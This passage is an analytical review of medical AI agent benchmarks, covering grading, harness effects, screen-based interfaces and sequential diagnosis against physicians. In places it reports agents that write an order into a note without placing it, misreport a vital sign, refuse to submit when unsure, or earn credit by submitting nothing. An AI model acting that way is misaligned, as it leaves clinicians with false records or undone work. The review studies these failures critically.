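Treatment planning was the hardest task type for eight of the 12 models, though for GPT-5.5 it was practically level with prescribing. It includes adjusting several drugs over time, choosing a treatment before the cause is certain, and weighing risks against benefits. GPT-5.5 had 44 more successful attempts than Claude Opus 4.6. Most of these came from treatment planning and workups (deciding what tests a patient needs and what to do about an abnormal result), and only one came from interpreting results. Treatment planning and workups require the model to check, order and write down many things.

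### Incomplete more often than wrong

The team sorted every failed checkpoint by the ability it was meant to test. On average across the models, 50.4 percent of the failures were in clinical reasoning, 18.8 percent in carrying out actions, 18.4 percent in documentation and 12.4 percent in retrieving data. The team concludes that reasoning is the main bottleneck.

The reported numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because the team reports how the failures divide among the types but not how many checkpoints of each type there are. Three of the adrenal task's six checkpoints test reasoning. If the other tasks have a similar mix, an agent that failed every type of checkpoint at the same rate would also have half its failures in reasoning. The weakest model, Grok-4.20, had 54 percent of its failures in reasoning, 19 in action, 14 in retrieval and 13 in documentation, which is close to the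 mix in the adrenal task. A failure rate for each type would show whether the conclusion is right.

Action failures need the same caution. They make up around 14 to 21 percent of failures for all the models, but a model with fewer failures overall will also have fewer action failures if that share stays constant. The stable share therefore does not by itself show that the problem is largely independent of a model's ability, as the team reads it. GPT-5.5 had fewer action failures than Claude Opus 4.6, as it did in every other subcategory the team compared.

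The team's closer look at those two models is more useful than the overall shares. The models' reasoning failures were mostly omissions and rarely wrong conclusions, as explained in the grading section, so the adrenal run, with its mistaken diagnosis, is not typical. Retrieval usually failed because the agent never made the necessary search.

The most common failure in action tasks was that the agent described an order correctly in its note but never created it in the record. This would be dangerous in a hospital, since a doctor who reads "refer to cardiology" in a finished note may assume that the referral exists. The instructions may cause some of these failures. The adrenal task asks for a plan that includes referrals, saved to a file, while a separate general prompt tells the agent to use its tools to place orders. A specialist answering an e-consult would write the recommendation and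 leave the order to the doctor who asked, and an agent could reasonably do the same. Rerunning the tasks with a clearer prompt would show how many of these failures are misunderstandings.

Documentation accounts for a larger share of stronger models' failures: 28.1 percent for GPT-5.5, 22.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.4 percent for Grok-4.20. The team suggests that stronger models lose marks for omissions because they attempt fuller notes, while weaker models avoid these penalties by writing very little. This explanation is doubtful because a very short note leaves out more of the required elements, so the rubric should fail it too.

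The way documentation checkpoints work offers a simpler explanation. In the adrenal task, the documentation checkpoint requires seven elements, and most of the others require fewer. Suppose a weak agent gets any single element right 70 percent of the time and a strong one 95 percent of the time:

```
                          weak agent            strong agent
one element fails         1 − 0.70   = 0.30     1 − 0.95   = 0.05
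seven-element note fails  1 − 0.70^7 ≈ 0.92     1 − 0.95^7 ≈ 0.30
```

The weak agent's note is about three times as likely to fail as a single element, and the strong agent's is about six times as likely. Documentation would then make up a larger share of a strong model's failures, even though its notes were much better. Mistakes from every earlier step also carry over into the note. They are the main cause of documentation failures in both models, and they increase documentation's share in the same way.

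### What set GPT-5.5 apart

To explain GPT-5.5's lead, the team compared its runs with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude more often contradicted the chart. In one case, the chart listed pantoprazole, a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid), but Claude wrote that the patient was not taking any proton pump inhibitor. In other cases, it summarized a result when the rubric required the number. GPT-5.5 usually reported the data as written and covered more of the required items, such as every test in a set of blood work.

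GPT-5.5 made many more tool calls on the tasks where it had the advantage, and the team infers that deeper searching kept it closer to the facts. The team does not think GPT-5.5 knows more medicine. GPT-5.5 and Claude reached wrong conclusions about equally often, and Claude did better on eight tasks, where GPT-5.5 made the same kinds of mistakes.

The number of searches can't fully explain the scores. Kimi-K2.6 made slightly more calls than GPT-5.5 and completed 17 percent of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls and came third. Across the 12 models, the correlation between tool calls and pass@1 is only about 0.3. How an agent uses the results seems to matter at least as much. The pantoprazole error could have come either from never opening the drug list or from misreporting it.

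### Missing items and defensible choices

Some failures are clear errors, such as starting a new drug without giving a dose or making a false statement about which drugs a patient takes. But a doctor may deliberately leave out a test because the result would not change the treatment, or wait before referring a patient, as the agent in the adrenal run proposed to do. The rubric comes from one specialist's answer and can't separate deliberate omissions from careless ones. The team's analysis doesn't separate them either, so we can't tell how many of the "incomplete" failures a second specialist would have accepted. The rubrics also allow a partial pass, but the paper doesn't explain how one counts toward completing a task, which matters because so many failures are near misses.

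The marking also favors thoroughness. An agent fails a task if it leaves out one expected test but is usually not penalized for ordering five unnecessary ones, because the graders look for what should be in the record. GPT-5.5 tends to cover every item, which suits this marking. That may also be good medicine, but *PhysicianBench* does not measure the cost of extra tests, or the false alarms and follow-up procedures they can lead to. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that benchmarks for medical agents should assess careful use of resources and the safety of the process as well as the final output. Counting the unrequested orders in the existing runs would be an easy first step.

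Omissions can still cause harm. A physician checking an agent's plan can see a wrong dose on the page, but has to notice a missing safety warning without any prompt. An agent whose errors are mostly omissions could therefore be harder to supervise than one that makes visible mistakes.

The most serious gap is the lack of a physician baseline. The 11 physician reviewers checked tasks and solutions, but neither they nor any other physicians did the tasks from the chart and submitted their work to the same graders. Physicians might score surprisingly low because the scoring is so strict. By the calculation in the grading section, a physician with an independent 90 percent chance of satisfying each checkpoint would complete about 49 percent of the tasks, roughly the same as GPT-5.5. Physicians might not reach even 90 percent, since outside clinicians in the analysis described earlier accepted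 the recommended potassium management in only two thirds of the cases they evaluated.

The missing physician baseline doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is as good as a physician. A specialist might well pass 98 percent of the checkpoints, and few endocrinologists would call a secondary disease primary with the answer in front of them, as the agent did. Without a baseline, the 46 percent is useful for comparing agents with each other but doesn't show much about how far they are from a doctor. The team's statement that agents remain far from handling such work on their own is better supported by pass^3, because an agent that solves only 28 of 100 tasks on all three attempts is unreliable whatever a physician would score. A first check would be to run the specialists' original replies through the graders, leaving out the checkpoints for orders. Any reply that failed would suggest that the rubric requires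 more than an expert thought necessary.

### Later runs

The first outside re-run, by Tang and Wang in October 2026, produced lower scores. They tested eight models on all 100 tasks, three times each, and GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 38 percent in the standard set-up, compared with 57.4 percent in May. The two teams may calculate pass@3 differently, but counting the tasks solved at least once would raise the May figure to 62 percent and widen the gap. GPT-5.4 fell much less, from 37.7 to 33 percent, so GPT-5.5's lead over it shrank from about 20 points to 5. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17 percent, although the older Sonnet 4.6 had scored 33.2 percent in May.

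Tang and Wang don't discuss the discrepancy. A stricter grader would probably have lowered both GPT models' scores by similar amounts. Tang and Wang limited each model turn to 16,000 output tokens, which might have hurt a model that reasons at length before acting, but this is a guess. With a harness built for healthcare, GPT-5.5 reached 45 percent. The ranking among strong models is evidently less stable than it appears in the May table.

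The re-run also supports the finding that many failures come from incomplete work. GPT-5.5 completed 80.1 percent of the intermediate steps and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 78.1 percent, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks, presumably because its missed steps were concentrated in fewer tasks.

The newest scores, from November 2026, come from a harder setting. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks through a simulated hospital screen, which they operated by mouse and keyboard. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tied for the best result on all 100 tasks, at 3 percent. Because of the cost, the team ran commercial models on only a tenth of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra solved one of its ten, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved none. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent,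 so it doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Terra is worse than GPT-5.5 was in May.

The screens can't be the only reason for these scores, because GPT-6.1 Terra completed every MedAgentBench task in its sample using the same mouse and keyboard. Qiao and colleagues describe one of the long tasks, in which a patient with a drug-resistant urinary infection is about to start chemotherapy. The agent has to assess the patient's kidney function, choose an antibiotic that will work and document that it is safe. It fails if any part is missing.

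The published results on the full set do not yet include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These models would probably beat May's best score of 46 percent through the data interface, since Opus 5.5 completed 43 of 75 tasks on Microsoft's HealthAgentBench, compared with 24 for Opus 5.

HealthRex, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, is preparing PhysicianBench-UI, a version in which agents work through screens. *SimEHR*, the group's preview of that environment, argues that scores from clean, well-formatted input are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a real chart. The criticism applies more to exam questions than to the group's own benchmark, where the agent already has to find the relevant entries. But the agent uses a data interface there, so it skips some of a physician's work, such as finding the right tab, reading a scanned report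 and signing an order so that it doesn't stay a draft.

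## Screens, forms and the software around the model

Every score so far comes from a model working through one interface inside one harness, and changing either can affect the score as much as changing the model. GPT-4.1, for example, scored about twice as high on MedAgentBench in one harness as in another. Most of these agents used a data interface that hospital staff never see. Doctors and clerks work on screens, and an agent will have to do the same where the software has no data interface, as is common with insurers' websites and older administrative systems.

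### The same tasks by data interface and by screen

SimEHR, the HealthRex preview described earlier, makes agents do the screen work that a data interface lets them skip. For example, agents must sign their orders, because no pharmacy or laboratory will act on an unsigned order, even though it may look finished to the agent that typed it. PhysicianBench-UI, the planned set of tasks for this environment, does not appear to have public scores as of early December 2026. Qiao and colleagues cite an anonymous manuscript called PhysicianUIBench, which describes a test of 100 tasks on a realistic record screen and may be the same project.

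One study gives the most direct measure of how working through a screen affects performance. It gave GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, 601 tasks in two versions with the same patient records and scoring rules. The model sent database queries or FHIR requests in one version, and read screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard in the other. It solved 173 tasks only with the data tools and 81 only on the screen.

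| Tasks | Data tools (percent) | Screen (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight sources that also supply training tasks | 64.7 | 44.7 |
| Average of the nine other sources | 69.3 | 43.5 |
| EHR-Complex, questions that span many tables | 64.7 | 5.9 |
| MedAgentBench | 53.3 | 80.0 |

Some of the instructions differed between the versions, but the gap was just as wide on the 396 tasks with identical wording (63.8 against 42.8 percent). The gap was largest on EHR-Complex, where one query can state every condition of a complicated question, but an agent using a screen has to set filters, read pages and keep track of what it has seen. On MedAgentBench, agents did better with the screen, perhaps because an order form supplies the fields that they would otherwise have to format themselves.

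Screens also keep settings from earlier actions. In one task, the agent needed a patient's full contraceptive history. With the data tools, it found implant records going back to 2012. On the screen, it searched for the hormone mestranol while an earlier search's date filter, 2018 to 2020, was still active. It later cleared the dates but did not repeat the search. The data-tool and screen versions earned the same score, so the grader did not detect the incomplete search.

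GPT-6.1 Terra, a stronger model, reviewed all 601 screen runs and found interface errors in 156. In 98 tasks, the agent acted on the wrong control or record, and in 46 it set up a search or form incorrectly. Once, while trying to save a vaccine order, it clicked the notes field instead, and the form stayed open until it clicked Save. In another task, the chart recorded 30 breaths per minute, which is dangerously fast for an adult, but the agent reported 18, the upper limit of the reference range. The agent still earned full credit on 53 of the 156 tasks, so in those it either recovered from the errors or they didn't affect the answer.

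### Rebuilt screens and a real record system

Researchers usually have to build their own screens, because commercial record software is proprietary. For *MedCUA-Bench*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used product manuals to rebuild 15 clinical workstations as web pages. They also tested agents on two pieces of real software, the open-source record system OpenEMR and a medical image viewer. The agents saw only screenshots and had 30 steps per task.

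GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of the 23 agents, 54.2 percent. On OpenEMR, no agent scored above 8.3 percent, which appears to be 2 tasks out of 24. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores to nested menus, pop-up windows, strict checks on the data entered and small click targets. Twenty-four tasks is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such low scores for every agent.

The step limit probably lowered the scores. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 ran out of steps in 43.3 percent of its runs, which accounts for nearly all of its failures. An agent with a correct plan still fails if it takes too many steps, and navigating a real record system with deep menus takes many steps.

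The benchmark also subtracts points for unsafe behavior:

```
reward = 1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0
         − 1.0 for each critical violation
         − 0.3 for each major violation
         − 0.05 for each minor violation
```

The reward can't fall below −1. An agent that completes a task but commits one major violation gets 0.7, and the run doesn't count as a success. A critical violation, one that could directly harm a patient, ends the run at once with a reward of at most zero, which is what an agent gets for doing nothing. Unlike all-or-nothing grading, this scoring distinguishes an agent that stops before finishing the task from one that acts on the wrong patient.

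### Insurance paperwork by mouse and keyboard

US hospitals need the insurer's approval, known as prior authorization, before some scans, procedures or drugs. If the insurer refuses to pay, the hospital can appeal. For *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) watched staff do such work for more than 100 hours and then wrote 135 tasks with hospital administrators. The agent works in four simulated websites: a record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. Sixty tasks concern prior authorization, 60 refused claims, and 15 orders for medical equipment.

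In a hard prior authorization task, the agent collects diagnosis codes and supporting notes from the chart, fills in the insurer's form, attaches the notes, submits the request and records the result in the chart. In some tasks a required document is missing or invalid, and the agent should stop. The tasks have about 13 graded steps on average, and the agent fails the task if it misses any of them.

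The same two models ran both in a plain harness written by the researchers and in the computer-use software that each model's own developer provides:

| Percent correct | Claude Opus 4.6, plain | Claude Opus 4.6, developer's | GPT-5.4, plain | GPT-5.4, developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 14.8 | 36.3 | 5.9 | 26.7 |
| Finding information | 88.5 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 96.1 |
| Filling in forms | 23.4 | 88.9 | 36.7 | 84.9 |
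| Transferring documents | 49.3 | 92.3 | 44.3 | 94.3 |
| Clinical reasoning | 32.0 | 61.3 | 22.3 | 77.0 |

(The whole-task figures for three of the four columns come from adding up the published results by task type.)

GPT-5.4's clinical reasoning score more than tripled, although the model's medical knowledge was the same in both columns. In the plain harness, the agent presumably often never got to the point of making a decision, or got there without the facts it needed. Clumsy software can therefore lower the reasoning score in a long task, which is another reason for caution about the claim in *PhysicianBench* that reasoning is the main bottleneck.

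Bedi and colleagues read through Claude's runs and found that the agent often realized only once it was in an insurer's portal that it needed another fact from the chart, and it rarely went back for it. It also avoided downloading and uploading files. The harness showed it only its most recent steps and gave it a notepad for the rest, but it often failed to write down details it needed later. Agents generally did better when the harness gave them a text list of the buttons and fields on the page instead of a screenshot, but real portals seldom provide such a clean list.

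A weakness in the grading is that GPT-5.4 marked the 521 steps that involve free text and was also one of the models under test. A check on 60 of Claude's steps found 93.3 percent agreement with GPT-5.4's marks, but this doesn't show how GPT-5.4 marks its own work.

The team also trained Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, on 100 of the tasks and tested it on the other 35. It solved 14 (40 percent), up from 6 (about 17 percent) before training. The best commercial model solved 9 (26 percent). The test tasks used the same four websites as the training tasks, so Qwen may mostly have learned how to use those sites, much as the FHIR model in the Knorr study learned one server's conventions.

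These models date from spring 2026, but the harness still matters for newer ones. In November, Qiao and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 from their common harness into Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, with the same screens and controls. Its success rate on 559 tasks rose from 55.3 to 64.6 percent, and on the tasks it solved in both setups, it typically took 17 actions instead of 23.

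### Several roles and a handbook of 1,290 documents

Chen and colleagues at the company Actava AI built *χ-Bench* with several universities and hospitals. Its tasks are longer and depend more on written rules. They cover the hospital's side of prior authorization, the insurer's review of such requests, and care management, with 25 tasks each. The agent has 87 tools for operating 20 simulated applications, so it doesn't need a screen. It takes several roles in turn. In an insurer's review, it handles the request as an intake clerk, then a nurse, then a physician, and it can't undo a step after passing the case on. The rules are in a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance policies and medical criteria.

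The best agent scored 28.0 percent overall, but scores differed widely between the three areas. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed 41.3 percent of the insurer reviews and 18.7 percent of the prior authorizations. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex completed more of the prior authorizations, 29.3 percent, but only 1.3 percent of the care management tasks, where the agent has to hold a conversation with a patient.

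Five open-weight or independent models ran in four harnesses, and no model or harness was best overall because the ranking of each depended on the other. Kimi K2.6 did best in a harness called Hermes, at 15.6 percent, and worst in one called DeepAgents, at 3.1 percent, where a single malformed tool call could end the run. Qwen 3.6 Max also did best in Hermes, at 16.4 percent, but its worst harness was OpenClaw, at 4.9 percent.

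The handbook is also part of the software around the model, and including more of it did not always improve results. Without the sections on procedures, GPT-5.5's score on insurer reviews fell from 32.0 to 17.3 percent. In prior authorization, removing both the procedures and the medical library worked slightly better than removing only one. With only one removed, the agent kept checking and refused to submit when it was unsure.

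Two further experiments made the work more like a real job. In the first, the agent received all 25 cases in one area at once, in a single session. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 3.8 percent across the three areas. Memory length doesn't explain the low scores, because Claude had room for the entire session and still finished about as few cases as GPT-5.5, which had to compress its history several times. Both opened many cases, saved partial work and moved on. In the runs the team inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once.

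Neither agent submitted a prior authorization in these sessions, yet both scored 8 percent in that area (2 of 25 tasks). The correct outcome for two of the tasks is probably to submit nothing, so an agent that never submits gets them right. Empty answers in FHIR-AgentBench can earn credit in a similar way.

In the second experiment, one GPT-5.5 agent acted for the hospital and another for the insurer on 23 prior authorization cases. The hospital agent had completed 30.4 percent on its own, but the two agents together completed none. Some of this drop is expected because both sides had to pass every check. If each side succeeded independently in about 30 percent of cases, both would succeed in about 9 percent, or two cases. But 18 cases stalled because the insurer's agent, in its role as medical director, never finished a decision.

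The team sorted all 5,886 failed attempts by cause. In 35.4 percent, the agent made an error of medical or procedural judgment, often by misapplying the right criterion. In 23.3 percent, it never took a required final step. It got stuck, gave up or ran out of time in 15.6 percent, and misread a policy in 13.2 percent. Invented facts, a well-known weakness of language models, accounted for only 0.8 percent, but a human reviewer would still have many other errors to catch.

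### Adding support built for healthcare

Tang and Wang built a harness for healthcare agents, MedHarness, and measured its effect in *MedHarnessBench*. MedHarness gathers evidence, tracks progress, helps the agent recover from errors, checks that actions worked and controls what the agent may do. The benchmark has 342 tasks: the 100 from *PhysicianBench*, the 135 from *HealthAdminBench* and 107 that involve medical images and reports. Eight models attempted every task three times in each benchmark's standard set-up and three times with MedHarness. Each comparison kept the model, prompt, tools and limits the same.

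Besides completed tasks, Tang and Wang score seven aspects of how the agent worked. Here are the scores for a strong and a weak model on *PhysicianBench* without MedHarness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Process score | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care action fulfillment | The agent carried out the required actions, in valid form | 0.872 | 0.870 |
| Clinical resource competence | It used permitted tools correctly and made use of the results | 0.942 | 0.945 |
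| Patient–evidence alignment | It found the necessary facts, about the right patient | 0.776 | 0.672 |
| Clinical workflow continuity | It worked in a sensible order, recovered from errors and stopped at the right time | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| Clinical auditability | A reviewer could reconstruct what happened | 0.973 | 0.959 |
| Closed-loop verification | It confirmed the facts before acting and the result afterward | 0.464 | 0.342 |
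| Clinical conduct boundaries | It respected limits on privacy, authority and risk | 0.511 | 0.395 |

GPT-5.5's pass@3 was 38 percent and Gemini's was 7 percent, but the two agents barely differed on four of the seven scores. Both used the tools competently and in a sensible order. They differed in whether they found the right facts, checked their work and stayed within limits.

Each score combines simpler measurements. Patient–evidence alignment, for example, is

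```
w₁ × (required facts found / facts required)
   + w₂ × (1 if the agent worked on the right patient, otherwise 0)
```

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that found three of four facts but attached them to the wrong patient would still get 0.375. A hospital would regard that as a complete failure, so the score is better for diagnosing problems than for approving an agent.

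An agent can send an order that doesn't take effect because the server rejects it, a form stays open, or a signature is missing. Closed-loop verification, in which the agent searches the record afterward, can catch all three problems. The original MedAgentBench can't test this because it never saves orders.

MedHarness raised the verification score in 23 of 24 model-benchmark pairings. For Qwen3.7-Max on the administrative tasks, the score rose from 0.375 to 0.677. Because the harness does some of the checking that this score measures, the gains mainly show that the feature works as intended. Task completion is a better test, and pass@3 rose in 19 of the 24 pairings, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

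Most of the gains were modest, however. On *PhysicianBench*, six of the eight models gained between 2 and 7 percentage points and one lost a point. The eighth, Kimi K2.7 Code, rose from 2 to 15 percent. In the standard set-up it had found little of the required evidence and completed few of the required actions, so MedHarness may have fixed a basic mismatch between the model and the tools. Such a fix would be useful but would have little to do with healthcare.

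MedHarness's gain looks much larger in a smaller comparison. On 20 of the *PhysicianBench* tasks, GPT-5.5's pass@3 rose from 31 percent to 72 percent with MedHarness, while three general-purpose harnesses scored between 25 and 43 percent. On all 100 tasks, it rose only from 38 to 45 percent with MedHarness. If both results came from the same runs, the 20 sampled tasks would account for the entire gain, and MedHarness would have made no difference on the other 80. The results more likely came from separate runs. Either way, 7 points is the safer estimate of the gain.

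In several cases, step completion and task completion moved in opposite directions. With MedHarness, GPT-5.4 completed more of the steps in *HealthAdminBench* (63.3 percent, up from 54.3), but its pass@3 fell from 26.7 to 10.5 percent (from 36 tasks to 14). On *PhysicianBench*, it completed fewer steps (73.2 percent, down from 77.7) but slightly more tasks. The extra steps may have gone to tasks it never finished, and extra checking may have used up some of its 100 permitted actions elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also verified its work much more often on the administrative tasks but completed slightly fewer of them. A wrong order can pass verification, which confirms only that an order exists.

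Tang and Wang also tested whether the process scores respond to the right problems. They introduced one fault at a time into clean runs, such as deleting the evidence that the agent had confirmed an action. In all seven cases, the intended score fell the most on average. The largest drop identified the fault about 76 percent of the time. The scores therefore measure roughly what their names suggest, though nobody has yet shown that they predict harm to patients.

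### One model, several scores

The low GPT-5.5 baseline in *MedHarnessBench*, noted in the previous section, shows the risk of comparing scores across papers. Its pass@3 of 38 percent is below the pass@1 that *PhysicianBench* reports, though pass@3 can't be lower than pass@1 within one set of runs. The pass@3 gap between the papers is about 19 points, larger than the gain from MedHarness in almost every pairing. A reader who compared a new harness in one paper with a standard harness in another could easily credit the new one with a benefit it didn't produce, or miss a real one.

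GPT-5.4 on the 135 administrative tasks shows how far a single model's figures can spread:

| Set-up for GPT-5.4 on *HealthAdminBench* | Attempts | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness from Bedi and colleagues | 1 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI's computer-use software | 1 | 26.7 |
| Standard set-up from Tang and Wang | 3 (pass@3) | 26.7 |
| MedHarness | 3 (pass@3) | 10.5 |

All four figures are for the same model on the same tasks. A vendor could truthfully quote any of them, so a hospital would need to know which software and how many attempts produced the number, and whether the purchase includes that software.

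## Diagnosis when the agent must ask for each test

The claim that AI agents now diagnose better than doctors comes mostly from tests of sequential diagnosis. The agent starts with a sentence or two about a patient, such as a man with fever and trouble breathing. It asks about symptoms, requests an examination and orders blood tests or scans. After each answer, it decides whether to continue or name the disease. The software around a model can change its score several-fold, as the insurance tasks showed, and physicians who take the same tests also work through unfamiliar software, which complicates the comparison.

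The writer of a full case, such as an exam question, has already picked out the relevant facts. In the sequential format, the agent learns about a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot, only if it asks. It therefore needs a good list of possible diseases (a differential diagnosis) from the start. Current models are worse at producing this list than at giving the final diagnosis, according to a JAMA Network Open study covered in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

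In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the requests contribute to diagnosis. Their agent, Decision2Care, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, so they could see its diagnosis at every stage of 546 emergency admissions. The agent was right in 59.3 percent of cases with the patient's history alone, and in 86.5 percent after it had requested examinations and tests.

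### Two tests from 2024

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turns MedQA exam questions into simulated consultations in which one language model plays the doctor, another plays the patient, and a third supplies test results. In this format, accuracy could fall below a tenth of the score on the original questions. A model that answered 80 percent of the exam questions correctly might therefore have solved fewer than 8 percent of the simulated cases.

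*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still includes the test. The doctor model has up to 20 turns by default, and a moderator model decides whether its diagnosis and the reference describe the same disease. Today's strong models are unlikely to collapse as badly as models did in 2024, since OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, solved 78.6 percent of much harder cases in a similar format, described below.

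The second test, *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024), uses real charts of patients with abdominal disease, drawn from MIMIC. The model has to request the examination, laboratory tests and imaging before it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The accompanying paper in Nature Medicine concluded that the models of the time were not reliable enough to manage complex cases on their own.

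Models have improved a great deal on this kind of case. Bao and colleagues ran three language models in MIRA-v2, an agent that requests its findings step by step, on MIMIC admissions. The first four diseases in the table are the ones that Hager and colleagues used, though the admissions are not exactly the same:

| Disease | Admissions | GPT-OSS-120B (percent) | GLM-5 (percent) | Claude Sonnet 5 (percent) |
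|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 129 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 91.0 |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 54 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 95.6 |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 94.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Urinary tract infection | 18 | 60.0 | 78.9 | 82.2 |
| Pulmonary embolism (clot in the lung) | 15 | 70.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
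| All 12 diseases tested | 546 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 91.7 |

Across the four abdominal diseases, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed about 96 percent of cases correctly, and newer models would probably do only slightly better. For pneumonia, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both got only about half of the cases right, and Decision2Care got 45.7 percent. When such different systems all do badly on a disease, the record may lack something that the treating doctors knew, or the recorded diagnosis may be doubtful.

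### A gatekeeper, a judge and a bill

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses harder cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from 304 teaching cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. Science published the study in October 2026. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, which antibiotics had not helped. The agent can ask questions and order tests, but it can submit a diagnosis only once.

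A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the diagnosis, and releases only what a specific request would reveal. It rejects vague orders such as "blood work" and does not interpret results.

Agents and physicians often ordered tests that the published case didn't contain. At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available". Nori and colleagues noticed that this let the agent infer that it was on the wrong track, so they had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

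A second model, the judge, scores how closely the agent's diagnosis matches the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A 4 means the agent named the right disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. When the team's own physicians marked 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those they thought it was too strict.

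SDBench also charges for the workup:

```
cost = $300 × number of visits + price of every test ordered
```

Consecutive questions count as one visit, which ends when the agent orders a test. An agent that asks questions, orders a scan and then asks more questions is charged $600 for two visits, plus the price of the scan. Test prices come from one large US health system's 2023 list. These charges discourage ordering every test, but they leave out the pain, risk and delay that tests can cause.

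These were the results in the 2025 preprint:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (percent) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, no reference materials | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3 in several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5 | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a harness in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests to distinguish them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. Another looks for cheaper tests, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the harness, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong.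 The panel asked about hand sanitizer first, confirmed the answer with a targeted test and spent $795.

Without a budget, o3's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 81.9 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, but costs fell by 40 percent. Weaker models gained more accuracy. Newer models still sometimes get stuck on a first idea. In *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, the Chinese technology column 字母榜 (2026) retells a case from the Science paper in which a patient had falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 pursued a nerve disease. The panel connected the gums with a stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

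### Physicians without reference materials

The 19.9 percent for physicians comes from 21 generalists in the US or UK, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their questions to the gatekeeper in a chat window and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, mainly because the published cases and their answers are online. The best physician got 41 percent right. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, because the models did better on the 56.

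A family doctor would normally refer such a case to a specialist or look things up, but SDBench has no option to refer. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for primary care, adds one, so an agent can earn credit for recognizing that a patient needs a referral.

In the Science version, physicians could use textbooks and the internet, but MAI-DxO was still more than twice as accurate, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters report. 字母榜 reports accuracy of about 83 percent for MAI-DxO and 36 percent for physicians. If the two groups of physicians were comparable, the earlier version's ban on reference materials accounted for a good part of the original gap between physicians and models. The remaining gap is still large, and these systems seem to beat a generalist working alone on rare and puzzling cases. The study did not compare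 them with the specialist or team that such a patient would eventually see.

### MIRA in the emergency department

Ferber and colleagues tested their agent, MIRA, on more ordinary illnesses. They drew 574 emergency admissions from MIMIC, each with one of eight diseases. Seven are named in the first table above, and the eighth, pancreatic cancer, made up about 4 percent of the admissions. MIRA was built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and used o1-preview for planning.

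MIRA starts with the patient's main complaint and talks with a second language model that plays the patient from the written history. The agent can order any of 246 laboratory tests, 28 urine tests and 176 microbiology tests. It can also request an examination and imaging of a chosen body part, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit the patient. Most of its 85,000 options are procedure codes. The software accepts only valid codes, so the agent can't order a test that doesn't exist. The agent has to finish after 20 turns of conversation.

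MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9 percent of the 574 cases. It did best on appendicitis (98.6 percent) and worst on pneumonia (72.4 percent). On 311 of the cases, Ferber and colleagues compared it with two groups of German physicians. One group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years in practice. The other had a radiologist, a cancer and blood specialist, and four residents, one of whom had just passed the licensing exam.

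| | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (percent) | 87.8 | 78.1 | 71.1 |
| Correct in pancreatitis, 42 cases (percent) | 95.2 | 78.6 | 61.9 |
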